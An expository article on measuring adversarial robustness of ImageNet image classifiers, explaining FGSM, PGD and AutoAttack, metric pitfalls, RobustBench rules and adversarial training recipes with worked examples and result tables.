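# Adversarial robustness on ImageNet under AutoAttack: ensembles, smooth activations and denoising filters in competition entries

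## What does a robust accuracy score on ImageNet measure?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone has deliberately altered its input to make it fail. Researchers study it mostly on image classifiers, which name the object in a photograph. Slight changes to the pixel values can make an ordinary classifier call a panda a gibbon, even though a person would not notice the changes.

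Google Brain organised a competition on adversarial robustness in 2017. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes how teams submitted attacks and classifiers, and the organisers ran every attack against every classifier. Entrants in such contests tend to start with adversarial training, which means training a network on images altered to fool it. They then add smoother activation functions (the simple nonlinear functions between a network's layers), filters that remove noise, or an average over several networks. Robust accuracy, the usual measure of the result, is the percentage of test images that a classifier still gets right after an attack. Two scores are comparable only if the evaluators allowed the same size of alteration, ran the same kind of attack and counted images the same way.

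### The images and the classifier

"ImageNet" in this literature nearly always means the 1,000-class dataset described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). It has 1,281,167 training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs, 50 for each class, and every photograph has one label. Some classes are very similar, such as the 120 breeds of dog. The organisers kept the labels of a further 100,000 test images hidden, so robustness researchers score their models on the validation images, which some papers call the test set.

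A typical evaluation crops each photograph to 224 × 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives 150,528 numbers. It returns 1,000 scores, one per class, which researchers call logits; the class with the largest logit is the answer. A function called softmax turns the logits $f_i$ into probabilities, and the loss measures how little probability went to the correct class $y$:

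$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}, \qquad \ell = -\log p_y$$

Ordinary training computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the network's weights and changes the weights to reduce the loss. The same calculation can give the gradient with respect to the image, which has 150,528 numbers, one for each value in the image. Each number is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to increase the loss.

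### What a radius of 4/255 allows

An adversarial example is an image $x + \delta$ that the model misclassifies although the perturbation $\delta$ is small. "Small" needs a definition, and the common one is a limit on the largest change to any single value:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation radius. At ε = 4/255, all 150,528 values can change at once, each moving up or down by up to 4 units on the 0–255 scale, independently of the others. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124. A red value of 2 can only end up between 0 and 6, since the result must still be a valid image.

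Much of the damage from a small perturbation comes from changing every input at once. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) illustrates this with a model that computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 150,528 inputs, ε = 4/255 and an illustrative $m$ of 0.01, the sum grows by about 24, though no input moves by more than 1.6% of its range. Random noise of the same size changes the sum far less because its contributions mostly cancel. The paper also reports changing the answer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier of the time, with a perturbation no larger than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

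The perturbation radius specifies only what the attacker can do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask evaluators to state a full threat model, which also covers the attacker's goal and knowledge. They concede that a per-pixel limit is a poor match for real attackers, who can rotate an image or paste something onto it. They defend the limit on the grounds that a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. A classifier that withstands attacks within the limit may still fail under those conditions.

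### How an attacker finds the perturbation

The simplest attack, which Goodfellow and his co-authors called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, keeps only the signs, and moves every pixel value by the full radius in the direction of its sign.

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)$$

Take a toy image of three values, (100, 150, 200), and a classifier with two classes, cat and dog. The correct answer is cat. Suppose the cat logit minus the dog logit is

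$$d = 0.10\,x_1 - 0.20\,x_2 + 0.15\,x_3 - 9$$

For this image $d = 1$, so the classifier assigns "cat" a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. The gradient of the loss is about (−0.027, +0.054, −0.040), with signs (−, +, −). One step at ε = 4/255 gives (96, 154, 196), where $d = -0.8$, the probability of "cat" is 0.31, and the loss is 1.17, so the classifier predicts "dog". At ε = 2/255 the same step gives (98, 152, 198) and $d = 0.1$, so the classifier still predicts "cat".

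Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x^t))\right)$$

The projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge. Attackers usually start from a random point inside that range. Suppose the toy attack starts at (103, 149, 198) with α = 2/255. The first step reaches (101, 151, 196). The second would reach (99, 153, 194), but 194 is 6 away from the original 200, so the projection returns it to 196. Two more steps end at (96, 154, 196), the same point FGSM reached, because the toy model is linear and its gradient signs never change. In a deep network, the signs change as the image changes, and PGD finds perturbations that a single step misses.

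In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued that PGD is about as good as any attack that uses only gradients. Their evidence came from two datasets of small images. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five examples, and the final losses for each example fell in a narrow band with no outliers. Gradient search is therefore unlikely to find a much better perturbation, though one could still exist.

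### From attacked images to a percentage

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy at radius ε is the share that it still classifies correctly after the attack:

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i + \delta_i) = y_i\right], \qquad \|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $f(\cdot)$ is the predicted class, and the bracket equals 1 when the prediction is right and 0 otherwise. Ideally $\delta_i$ would be the worst perturbation within the radius, but finding it for a large network would take too long, so evaluators use whatever their attack finds. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a better attack can only lower it. To compare models consistently, the field has largely settled on AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks.

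Plotting robust accuracy against the radius gives the robustness curve. Its height at ε is the share of images whose breaking radius is larger than ε (the toy image's is about 2.2/255). The curve starts at clean accuracy and never rises. Carlini and his co-authors use it to catch faulty evaluations. If measured accuracy rises with the radius, something is wrong with the attack. At a radius of half the pixel range, the attacker can turn every photograph into the same flat grey, so no classifier can beat guessing, which on ImageNet means 0.1%. The curves of two classifiers can cross, so which one scores higher can depend on the radius the evaluator picked.

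The precision of a robust accuracy score also depends on how many images are attacked. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) reported 47% robust accuracy at 4/255, a record at the time, but they attacked only the first 1,000 images to save computation. The margin of sampling error is about three percentage points either way with 1,000 images, and would be under half a point with all 50,000.

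Some papers count only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack. *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021), a large ImageNet benchmark, reports the fraction of these that the model still classifies correctly under attack. *Gradient Concealment* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls the same quantity "attack robustness" and argues that attacking an image the model already gets wrong is meaningless. That is a fair point about attacks, but the measure equals robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, so it always makes a model look more robust than robust accuracy does. The table shows three ordinary networks from Pei and colleagues' results, under FGSM at 2/255. The third column, robust accuracy, is the product of the first two.

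| Network | Clean accuracy | Attack robustness | Share of all images still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.9% | 33.6% | 26.1% |
| WideResNet-50 | 78.2% | 26.1% | 20.4% |
| Swin-Transformer-S | 82.9% | 25.4% | 21.1% |

Attack robustness divides robust accuracy by clean accuracy, which raises ResNet-50's score by more than seven points. It also ranks WideResNet-50 above Swin-Transformer-S, which has the higher robust accuracy. The effect grows with the difference in clean accuracy between models. For example, a model with 80% clean and 40% robust accuracy scores 50% on attack robustness, while a model with 60% and 36%, worse on both measures, scores 60%.

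The same results show that accuracy under a weak attack is poor evidence of robustness. None of these networks had any defence, yet ResNet-50 still classified about a quarter of all images correctly under FGSM at 8/255, compared with none under PGD at the same radius.

### What the attacker knows

The formulas above require gradients, so they assume a white-box attacker, who has the architecture and all the weights. Carlini and his co-authors treat this as the proper default. A designer cannot count on keeping a defence secret, and a classifier that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands a less informed one, but the reverse may not hold.

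In a query-based attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the output, either the class probabilities or just the top class. The attacker submits many images to work out which changes push the model toward a wrong answer. This is slow, and more than 100,000 queries is not unusual.

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on their own network, without access to the target, and then submits them to the target. Kurakin and colleagues estimate that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of examples carry over, depending on the two models and the dataset. Because some examples fail to carry over, scores under transfer attacks tend to be high. Mądry and colleagues' network for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against transfer attacks. The choice of source network can matter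 just as much. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow lowered an ImageNet defence's transfer score from 66.6% to 47.1% by computing the attack on a different network.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks

An untargeted attacker succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer. A targeted attacker needs one particular wrong answer, and tries to get it by lowering the loss for that class instead of raising the loss for the correct one. In ImageNet evaluations, the target is often chosen at random from the 999 wrong classes.

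Suppose a network correctly classifies a photograph of a husky. The husky logit exceeds the malamute logit by 2 and the teapot logit by 15, and perturbations within the radius can shift any such gap by at most 5. An untargeted attack succeeds by changing the prediction to malamute. A randomly targeted attack can reach its target only if the husky logit leads that class by less than 5. If ten of the 999 other classes are that close, about 1% of draws select one of them. On the other draws, the attack pushes towards a class it cannot reach, such as teapot, and may well leave the prediction at husky. The image then counts as robust under the randomly targeted attack but not under the untargeted one. How often this happens depends on the network, so a score under random targets cannot be converted into an untargeted one.

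Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow reported only targeted results on ImageNet, which they considered more meaningful. They have a point, because ImageNet has 120 dog breeds and many successful untargeted attacks cause confusions that a person might also make. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) replied in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* that forcing a classifier to output a chosen wrong class is harder than causing any error, so a successful targeted attack is more impressive, but a defence shown to resist only targeted attacks is less so. Their argument seems right for anyone who wants to know whether a classifier's answers can be trusted.

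They also tested the defence itself, which had a claimed accuracy of 27.9% under targeted attack at 16/255. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 cut the accuracy substantially, and using up to 1,000 steps cut it to 0.6% under targeted attack and 0.1% under untargeted attack. Kannan and his co-authors accepted the result for the models they had released, but said the published figures came from unreleased ones.

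Targeted evaluations also report the attack success rate, which is the share of images that the model assigns to the target class. Subtracting this rate from 100% does not give accuracy, because the model can assign an image to a class that is neither correct nor the target. Engstrom and colleagues' targeted attack succeeded on 98.6% of images and left 0.6% correctly classified, while the remaining 0.8% were assigned to other wrong classes.

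"Multi-targeted" attacks, despite their name, are a thorough form of untargeted attack. Qin and colleagues attacked each image towards every wrong class in turn and counted the image as misclassified if any attempt worked. On CIFAR-10, this cut the accuracy of one of their adversarially trained networks from 54.0%, under a plain untargeted attack, to 48.8%.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the attacker's search inside the training loop. In Mądry and colleagues' formulation, with θ for the network's weights and $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of labelled images, it is a single min-max problem:

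$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta) \right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack on each training image, in practice a limited number of PGD steps. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the resulting images.

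## How does AutoAttack work, and when can its score be trusted?

Testing an adversarially trained network with the same PGD that trained it is a weak check. An evaluator who chooses PGD's settings badly will also unintentionally overestimate the network's robustness. AutoAttack removes that choice by running four attacks with the same settings on every network. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran it on 49 deterministic classifiers from papers that proposed defences. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported for 48 of them, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. The exception was a CIFAR-10 network by Qin and colleagues, who had already attacked it with 180 restarts of a PGD variant. AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their figure with far less computation.

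Croce and Hein trace many of the inflated scores to ordinary PGD's fixed step size and to the loss that PGD is designed to raise, cross-entropy ($-\log p_y$).

### An attack that sets its own step size

The first attack in the set is Auto-PGD, or APGD, on the cross-entropy loss. Each iteration takes a gradient step of size η and then blends it with the previous move:

$$z = \Pi\left(x^k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x^k))\right)$$

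$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + 0.75\,(z - x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\right)$$

The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the permitted range. At ε = 4/255 that is 8 units on the 0–255 scale, so the first gradient step pushes every pixel value to the edge of its range. The attack explores the range with large steps, then refines the best image found with smaller ones.

The attack decides when to shrink η by watching its own progress. In a run of 100 iterations, it reviews the step size at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves η if either of these holds:

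- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss;
- η stayed the same at the last review, and the best loss so far has not improved since.

After halving η, the attack continues from the best image it has found. For example, if the loss rises on 15 of the first 22 steps (68%), η falls from 8 units to 4. If the loss then rises on 14 of the next 19 steps (74%), η falls to 2. If it rises on 13 of the next 16 (81%), η stays at 2.

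The gain from this rule is modest. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained for robustness under the per-pixel limit. Average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the PGD version that most often did best, and 54.00% under APGD. APGD was weaker than PGD mainly on networks where an extreme fixed step of 2ε worked best, probably because their gradients were so misleading that something close to random search did better. Replacing the loss made a much larger difference, lowering the average under APGD to 48.53%.

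### A loss that rescaling cannot blunt

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x \ell = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x f_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x f_i$$

When the network is almost certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so both terms are close to zero. Computers usually store these numbers with 32 bits, and very small probabilities round to exactly zero. The gradient is then zero too, so it has no sign to set the direction of the next step, and the attack stays where it is. Large logits alone can cause this. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes none of the network's predictions, so the network is no more robust, but PGD on cross-entropy may fail.

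This is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. Croce and Hein's answer is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{f_y - \max_{i \neq y} f_i}{f_{\pi_1} - f_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $f_{\pi_1}$ and $f_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the correct class's lead over its closest rival, so the loss lies between −1 and 0 while the prediction is right and turns positive once a rival takes the lead. Take a classifier with four classes and a photograph of a husky:

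| | Original network | Every logit × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits: husky, malamute, wolf, teapot | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 500, 300, 100, 0 |
| Probability of husky | 0.86 | 1 |
| Probability of malamute | 0.12 | about 10⁻⁸⁷, stored as 0 |
| Cross-entropy gradient | usable | exactly zero |
| DLR loss | −2/4 = −0.5 | −200/400 = −0.5 |

The factor of 100 cancels for every image, so the two networks have identical DLR losses and therefore identical gradients. A constant added to every logit also cancels, because the formula contains only differences between logits.

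The numerator of DLR, used alone, is an older loss by Carlini and Wagner. It also avoids the vanishing probabilities, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits. It did about as well as DLR on average, but on individual networks it was up to 21 points worse and never more than 5 points better.

AutoAttack's second component is APGD on a targeted form of this loss, where $t$ is the class the attack aims for:

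$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = -\frac{f_y - f_t}{f_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(f_{\pi_3} + f_{\pi_4})}$$

The denominator had to change because, if the target were the wolf, the third-ranked class, the old denominator would equal the numerator, and the loss would stay at −1 whatever the attack did. The attack runs 100 iterations towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered image. This takes much less computation than trying all 999 wrong ImageNet classes, and the untried ones are the least likely to succeed. On the one ImageNet network that Croce and Hein tested at 4/255, untargeted APGD with the DLR loss left 32.0% of images correctly classified, and the nine-target version left 27.7%.

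Some networks appear robust only when the attack uses cross-entropy loss. One CIFAR-10 classifier without adversarial training had 89.5% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but 0% under targeted APGD. Targeted APGD was also the most reliable of AutoAttack's four attacks. On every network it came within 12 percentage points of the best attack, whereas APGD with cross-entropy could be 89 points behind.

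### FAB and Square

The third attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves toward a nearby point on it. AutoAttack counts the attack as successful if the final perturbation is no larger than ε.

The toy cat-and-dog model has a flat boundary. "Cat" leads by 1, and moving each of the three pixel values one unit in the worst direction cuts the lead by 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.45, so the boundary is 1/0.45, or about 2.2 units, away. A deep network's boundary curves, so FAB must repeat the estimate many times. The untargeted version needs a gradient for every class at every iteration, which takes too much computation with 1,000 classes, so AutoAttack uses the targeted version, again with nine targets.

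Square, the fourth attack, uses no gradients. It changes the colours inside randomly placed squares, keeps a change if the network's output moves closer to an error, and gradually shrinks the squares. It sends the network up to 5,000 queries per image. It is usually the weakest of the four because it uses only the network's outputs, but gradient masking cannot affect it.

### Counting only the images that survive all four

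An image counts as robust only if every attack $a$ in the set fails on it:

$$\mathrm{RA}_{\mathrm{AA}}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{a}\, \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i + \delta_i^{(a)}) = y_i\right]$$

The combined score cannot be higher than the lowest individual one, and it is lower when the attacks succeed on different images. In practice, the attacks run in sequence, each only on the images that survived the earlier ones. A fragile image may be misclassified within the first 100 iterations, while a robust one goes through 1,900 iterations of the three gradient-based attacks and then all 5,000 of Square's queries.

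Croce and Hein's ImageNet result at 4/255 is for an adversarially trained network that Engstrom and others released in 2019 with a software library called Robustness:

| Attack | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 63.4% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 31.0% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 27.7% |
| FAB, targeted | 28.4% |
| Square | 46.8% |
| All four, worst case per image | 27.6% |

The network's creators had reported 33.38%, nearly six points more than AutoAttack's 27.6%. Of the 1,000 images Croce and Hein attacked, 277 survived targeted APGD and 276 survived all four attacks, so the other three attacks broke only one more image. For an ordinary adversarially trained network, AutoAttack's score therefore almost entirely reflects targeted APGD, its second component. The other attacks are a safeguard in case targeted APGD misses something.

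Running several different attacks helps on more unusual networks. Xiao and others built a CIFAR-10 classifier with an activation function that keeps only the largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image can switch values on and off, which makes the network's output jump and its gradients unreliable for finding adversarial examples. Targeted APGD left 32.3% of images correctly classified, and FAB found no adversarial examples. Square, which was the weakest attack on the ImageNet network, left 20.4%. The combined attacks left 18.5%, compared with the 52.4% that the original paper had reported.

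### Which models RobustBench admits

AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks assume that a network always gives the same output for the same image and has informative gradients. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) turned these assumptions into admission rules for a public leaderboard, which ranks ImageNet classifiers at a radius of 4/255. A model's gradient with respect to the image must generally be non-zero. This rules out, for example, a filter that rounds pixel values to a few levels, because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value unchanged. The model must also contain no randomness. It must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image, because computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or takes an extreme amount of computation.

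An ensemble that averages its members' probabilities meets all three rules if its members do. One that outputs only vote counts has zero gradients almost everywhere, and one that picks a member at random is not deterministic. A smooth denoising filter is allowed unless it adds random noise.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences outside the leaderboard's rules, unless they come with a mathematical guarantee, often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They accept that excluding these defences biases the leaderboard, but would rather leave out some good ones than publish badly inflated scores. That seems the right choice for a ranking, though a method's absence from the leaderboard is then no evidence against it.

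RobustBench requires entrants to have a public paper and share the trained weights, and its organisers run AutoAttack themselves. They list a model without weights only provisionally and mark its score as unverified. Because defenders could tune a model to a fixed, public test, the organisers also invite adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. A separate column gives the lowest accuracy to which any attack has reduced each model.

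### What the warnings catch

If Square fools the network on images where the gradient-based attacks failed, even though those attacks use more information about the network, something is probably wrong with the gradients. AutoAttack therefore prints a warning when Square lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the other attacks. When Croce and colleagues published their paper, Xiao's network was the only leaderboard entry with this warning. They ran Square on it with 30 random restarts instead of one, and its robust accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%.

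Square is a weak attack, so a missing warning is only limited evidence that the score can be trusted. On the ImageNet network above, robust accuracy was 19 points higher under Square than under targeted APGD. A defence that only hampered the gradient-based attacks could gain several points, and Square might still break too few extra images to trigger the warning.

In September 2021, Croce and Hein added automatic checks to the software for violations of the admission rules, including randomness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes the randomness warning as easy to miss, and reports having run the standard AutoAttack on a randomised ensemble without realising that it could fail there.

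### The version for randomised models

A randomised model can give different answers to the same image, so its robust accuracy has to be an average over several runs. Croce and Hein adapted their attacks to such models in four ways:

- APGD averages 20 gradients computed at the same image before each step, a technique called expectation over transformation.
- APGD uses only the untargeted losses, so the nine-target attack, normally the strongest component, drops out.
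- FAB drops out as well. It stops at or very near the decision boundary, where a little randomness can restore the correct answer.
- Square keeps a change only if it helps on average over 20 passes, and it gets 1,000 iterations instead of 5,000.

Even with this reduced set, Croce and Hein measured lower accuracies than the original papers reported in all nine randomised evaluations they repeated, and the drop exceeded ten points in seven of them. AutoAttack exposes bad defences, but its scores can still be inaccurate. *AutoAttackFix* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that AutoAttack selects adversarial examples by judging each one on a single evaluation, so chance can decide whether an attack counts as successful.

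### Searching for stronger attacks

A robust accuracy from AutoAttack is still an upper bound, and researchers have tried to lower it with automated searches and, in 2021, through a public attack competition. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that builds an attack for each defence from standard parts, including eight attack algorithms with their settings and a range of loss functions. The program can also attack an altered copy of the network, either removing a layer that obstructs the attack or using a smooth approximation of that layer's gradient. An adversarial example counts only if it also fools the original network.

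The program first picks the altered copy that is easiest to attack. It then tries 64 attack configurations on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one configuration remains. It runs the same search again on the images where that attack failed, and usually ends up with a sequence of three attacks.

Yao and colleagues tested 24 defences on CIFAR-10. On ten of them, the search found adversarial examples for an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of images compared with AutoAttack. The table shows some of the results, including those for three versions of one weak network.

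| Defence | Radius | AutoAttack | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak network, nothing added | 8/255 | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Same network, JPEG compression and distorted outputs | 8/255 | 15.3% | 5.2% |
| Same network, random rotation | 8/255 | 22.3% | 13.5% |
| Adversarially trained network with Xiao's activation | 4/255 | 64.9% | 17.7% |
| Network with a detector for suspicious images | 0.03 | 77.6% | 26.9% |

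The second row is a warning for anyone who puts a filter around a classifier. Under AutoAttack, JPEG compression and distorted output probabilities seemed to add ten points of robustness. The whole gain disappeared once the search removed the distortion from the copy of the model it attacked. Yao and colleagues had already accounted for the compression by giving AutoAttack a substitute gradient for layers without a usable one.

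The result for Xiao's activation depended heavily on computing time. The search lowered the score only to 63.6% with the normal time limit, but to 17.7% with a longer one. The longer search took 38 hours, while AutoAttack had taken under three. A modest search can therefore miss a large weakness, and so can experts. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose creators had already tried adaptive attacks.

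None of the ten large gaps was on a network that relied on adversarial training alone. Five of the 24 defences were leading RobustBench models of that kind, and on these the search and AutoAttack never differed by more than 0.08 points. This is good evidence that AutoAttack works on such networks, but every attack the search found for them was a variant of APGD, so these attacks might miss the same adversarial examples that APGD misses.

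*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) proposes variants of untargeted APGD that run much faster than targeted APGD. They start with cross-entropy and then switch to the untargeted DLR loss. The best variant adds a few early steps that push the image away from the class ranked tenth. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it left 31.40% accuracy after 648 seconds, while targeted APGD left 31.28% after 3,294 seconds. The older untargeted DLR attack left 32.52%. When used alongside targeted APGD, the new variants revealed almost no further weakness, lowering scores by at most 0.03 points compared with using the older attack in their place. Al-Najjar and Jelasity did not test full ImageNet.

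### How much AutoAttack overstates on ImageNet

The best figures for ImageNet come from *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022). Their method, AutoAE, builds a set of attacks one at a time, each time adding the attack and number of iterations that break the most additional images per iteration. They built the set on a single, fairly weak CIFAR-10 network and then ran it unchanged on leading RobustBench models. Cina, Rony and colleagues, who developed AttackBench to compare attacks, warn that new attacks often look better because they get a different set-up or more computation. That is less of a worry here, because Liu and colleagues capped AutoAE at 1,000 iterations in total.

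On 20 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, AutoAE's scores were 0.01 to 0.46 points below AutoAttack's. The gaps were larger on the five ImageNet models, which Liu and colleagues tested at 4/255 on 5,000 images. Three of these models came from Salman and others, one from Engstrom and others, and one, trained with a fast form of adversarial training, from Wong and others.

| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | AutoAE | Gap in points |
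|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman | 68.46% | 38.14% | 37.96% | 0.18 |
| Salman | 64.02% | 34.96% | 34.36% | 0.60 |
| Engstrom | 62.56% | 29.22% | 28.86% | 0.36 |
| Wong | 55.62% | 26.24% | 24.80% | 1.44 |
| Salman | 52.92% | 25.32% | 25.00% | 0.32 |

The average gap is 0.6 points. Engstrom's network is the one that scored 27.6% in Croce and Hein's original test, so its AutoAttack scores on the two image samples differ by more than its AutoAttack and AutoAE scores on the same sample.

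Liu and colleagues also built a second set of attacks specifically for the top CIFAR-10 model and reported a robust accuracy of 46.3%, against 66.5% with their general set. This gap would matter if it held up, but it is hard to believe as it stands. The new set consists of four familiar attacks from the same pool, with between 126 and 250 iterations each, and attacks of the same kinds had left the model's accuracy 20 points higher. Yao and colleagues also searched for attacks tailored to each network, and they found no such drop on any of their five adversarially trained models. The figure needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

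Even the small gaps can change a ranking. Wong's network scored 0.9 points higher than Salman's weakest under AutoAttack, but 0.2 points lower under AutoAE. On all 50,000 validation images, Wong's network again scored lower under AutoAE, with 24.4% against 24.7%. A lead of less than about 1.5 points under AutoAttack is therefore not enough to show that one adversarially trained ImageNet network is more robust than another.

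## What does adversarial training achieve on ImageNet, and how much depends on the training radius?

The most robust adversarially trained ImageNet networks keep about 60% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, up from 38% for the best network that Salman and others released in 2020. Better training recipes account for much of the rise. Nearly all of this work trains and tests at 4/255, which *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) describes as the most common setting for ImageNet. A network trained at either 4/255 or 8/255 is less accurate at the other radius than a network trained for that radius.

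### A training recipe, step by step

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, built up a recipe one change at a time. The full version runs as follows:

1. Start from a network that already classifies ordinary ImageNet photographs well.
2. Distort each training image heavily. The recipe crops it at random, changes its colours and geometry (RandAugment), mixes it with a second image (MixUp and CutMix) and blanks out a random rectangle.
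3. Attack the distorted image with two steps of APGD on the cross-entropy loss, at a radius of 4/255.
4. Update the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked image. The target probability for the correct class is slightly below 1, a trick called label smoothing. The learning rate climbs for the first 10 or 20 epochs (complete runs through the training set) and then falls gradually.
5. Keep a running average of the weights, $\tilde{w}_t = \beta\,\tilde{w}_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,w_t$, with β at 0.999 or above.
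6. Continue for 50 to 300 epochs, and keep the version of the network that is most robust on a separate set of 4,000 images.

The table shows robust accuracy at 4/255 for two small networks as Singh and colleagues added the main ingredients. The networks are ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, and ViT-S, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and lets each patch use information from all the others.

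| Recipe, each row adding to the one above | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, random crops only, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 31.8% |
| Start from an ordinary trained network | 41.6% | 39.1% |
| Heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 39.2% |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 48.6% | 44.0% |

The effect of one ingredient can depend on the others. Training failed when Singh and colleagues used heavy augmentation on a ConvNeXt with random starting weights. ViT-S gained almost nothing from augmentation until it was also trained for longer. Weight averaging had little or no effect, and starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million images, did not help.

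Ordinary training makes one forward and one backward pass through the network per image in each epoch. Every attack step adds another, so

$$\text{passes per image} = \text{epochs} \times (\text{attack steps} + 1)$$

Two attack steps triple the computation per epoch. The 50-epoch ConvNeXt-T took 150 passes per image and reached 46.5%, while an earlier ConvNeXt-T by Debenedetti and others took 220 passes and reached 44.4%. The count excludes the ordinary training of the starting network, so the shorter run saves computation only for someone who can download that network already trained. Returns diminish quickly beyond this point, with an increase from 150 passes to 900 adding 2.1 points. In a variant with a different first layer, a third attack step raised the count from 900 to 1,200 and added 0.7 points.

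### Replacing the patch stem

The first layer of these networks is called the stem. A patch stem cuts the image into separate squares, 4 × 4 pixels in ConvNeXt and 16 × 16 in ViT, and turns each square into a list of features in one step. A convolutional stem reaches the same resolution gradually. For ConvNeXt-T, Singh and colleagues used two convolutions with 3 × 3 windows that move two pixels at a time, so neighbouring windows overlap. Each convolution halves the width and height, from 224 pixels to 112 and then 56. ViT needs four such layers to reach 14 pixels. The convolutional stem adds 0.1% to ConvNeXt-T's parameters and 3.3% to ViT-S's.

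| Network, 300 epochs | Stem | Robust at 4/255 | Robust to ℓ₂ attack | Robust to ℓ₁ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | patch | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | convolutional | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ViT-S | patch | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S | convolutional | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |

The last two columns cover attacks that the networks were not trained against. An ℓ₂ attack limits the square root of the sum of squared changes, here to 2 with pixel values on a 0–1 scale. An ℓ₁ attack limits the sum of the absolute changes, here to 75. Changing all 150,528 values by 4/255 would give an ℓ₂ total of about 6 and an ℓ₁ total of about 2,360, so these attacks allow less change overall, but they can concentrate it on a few pixels.

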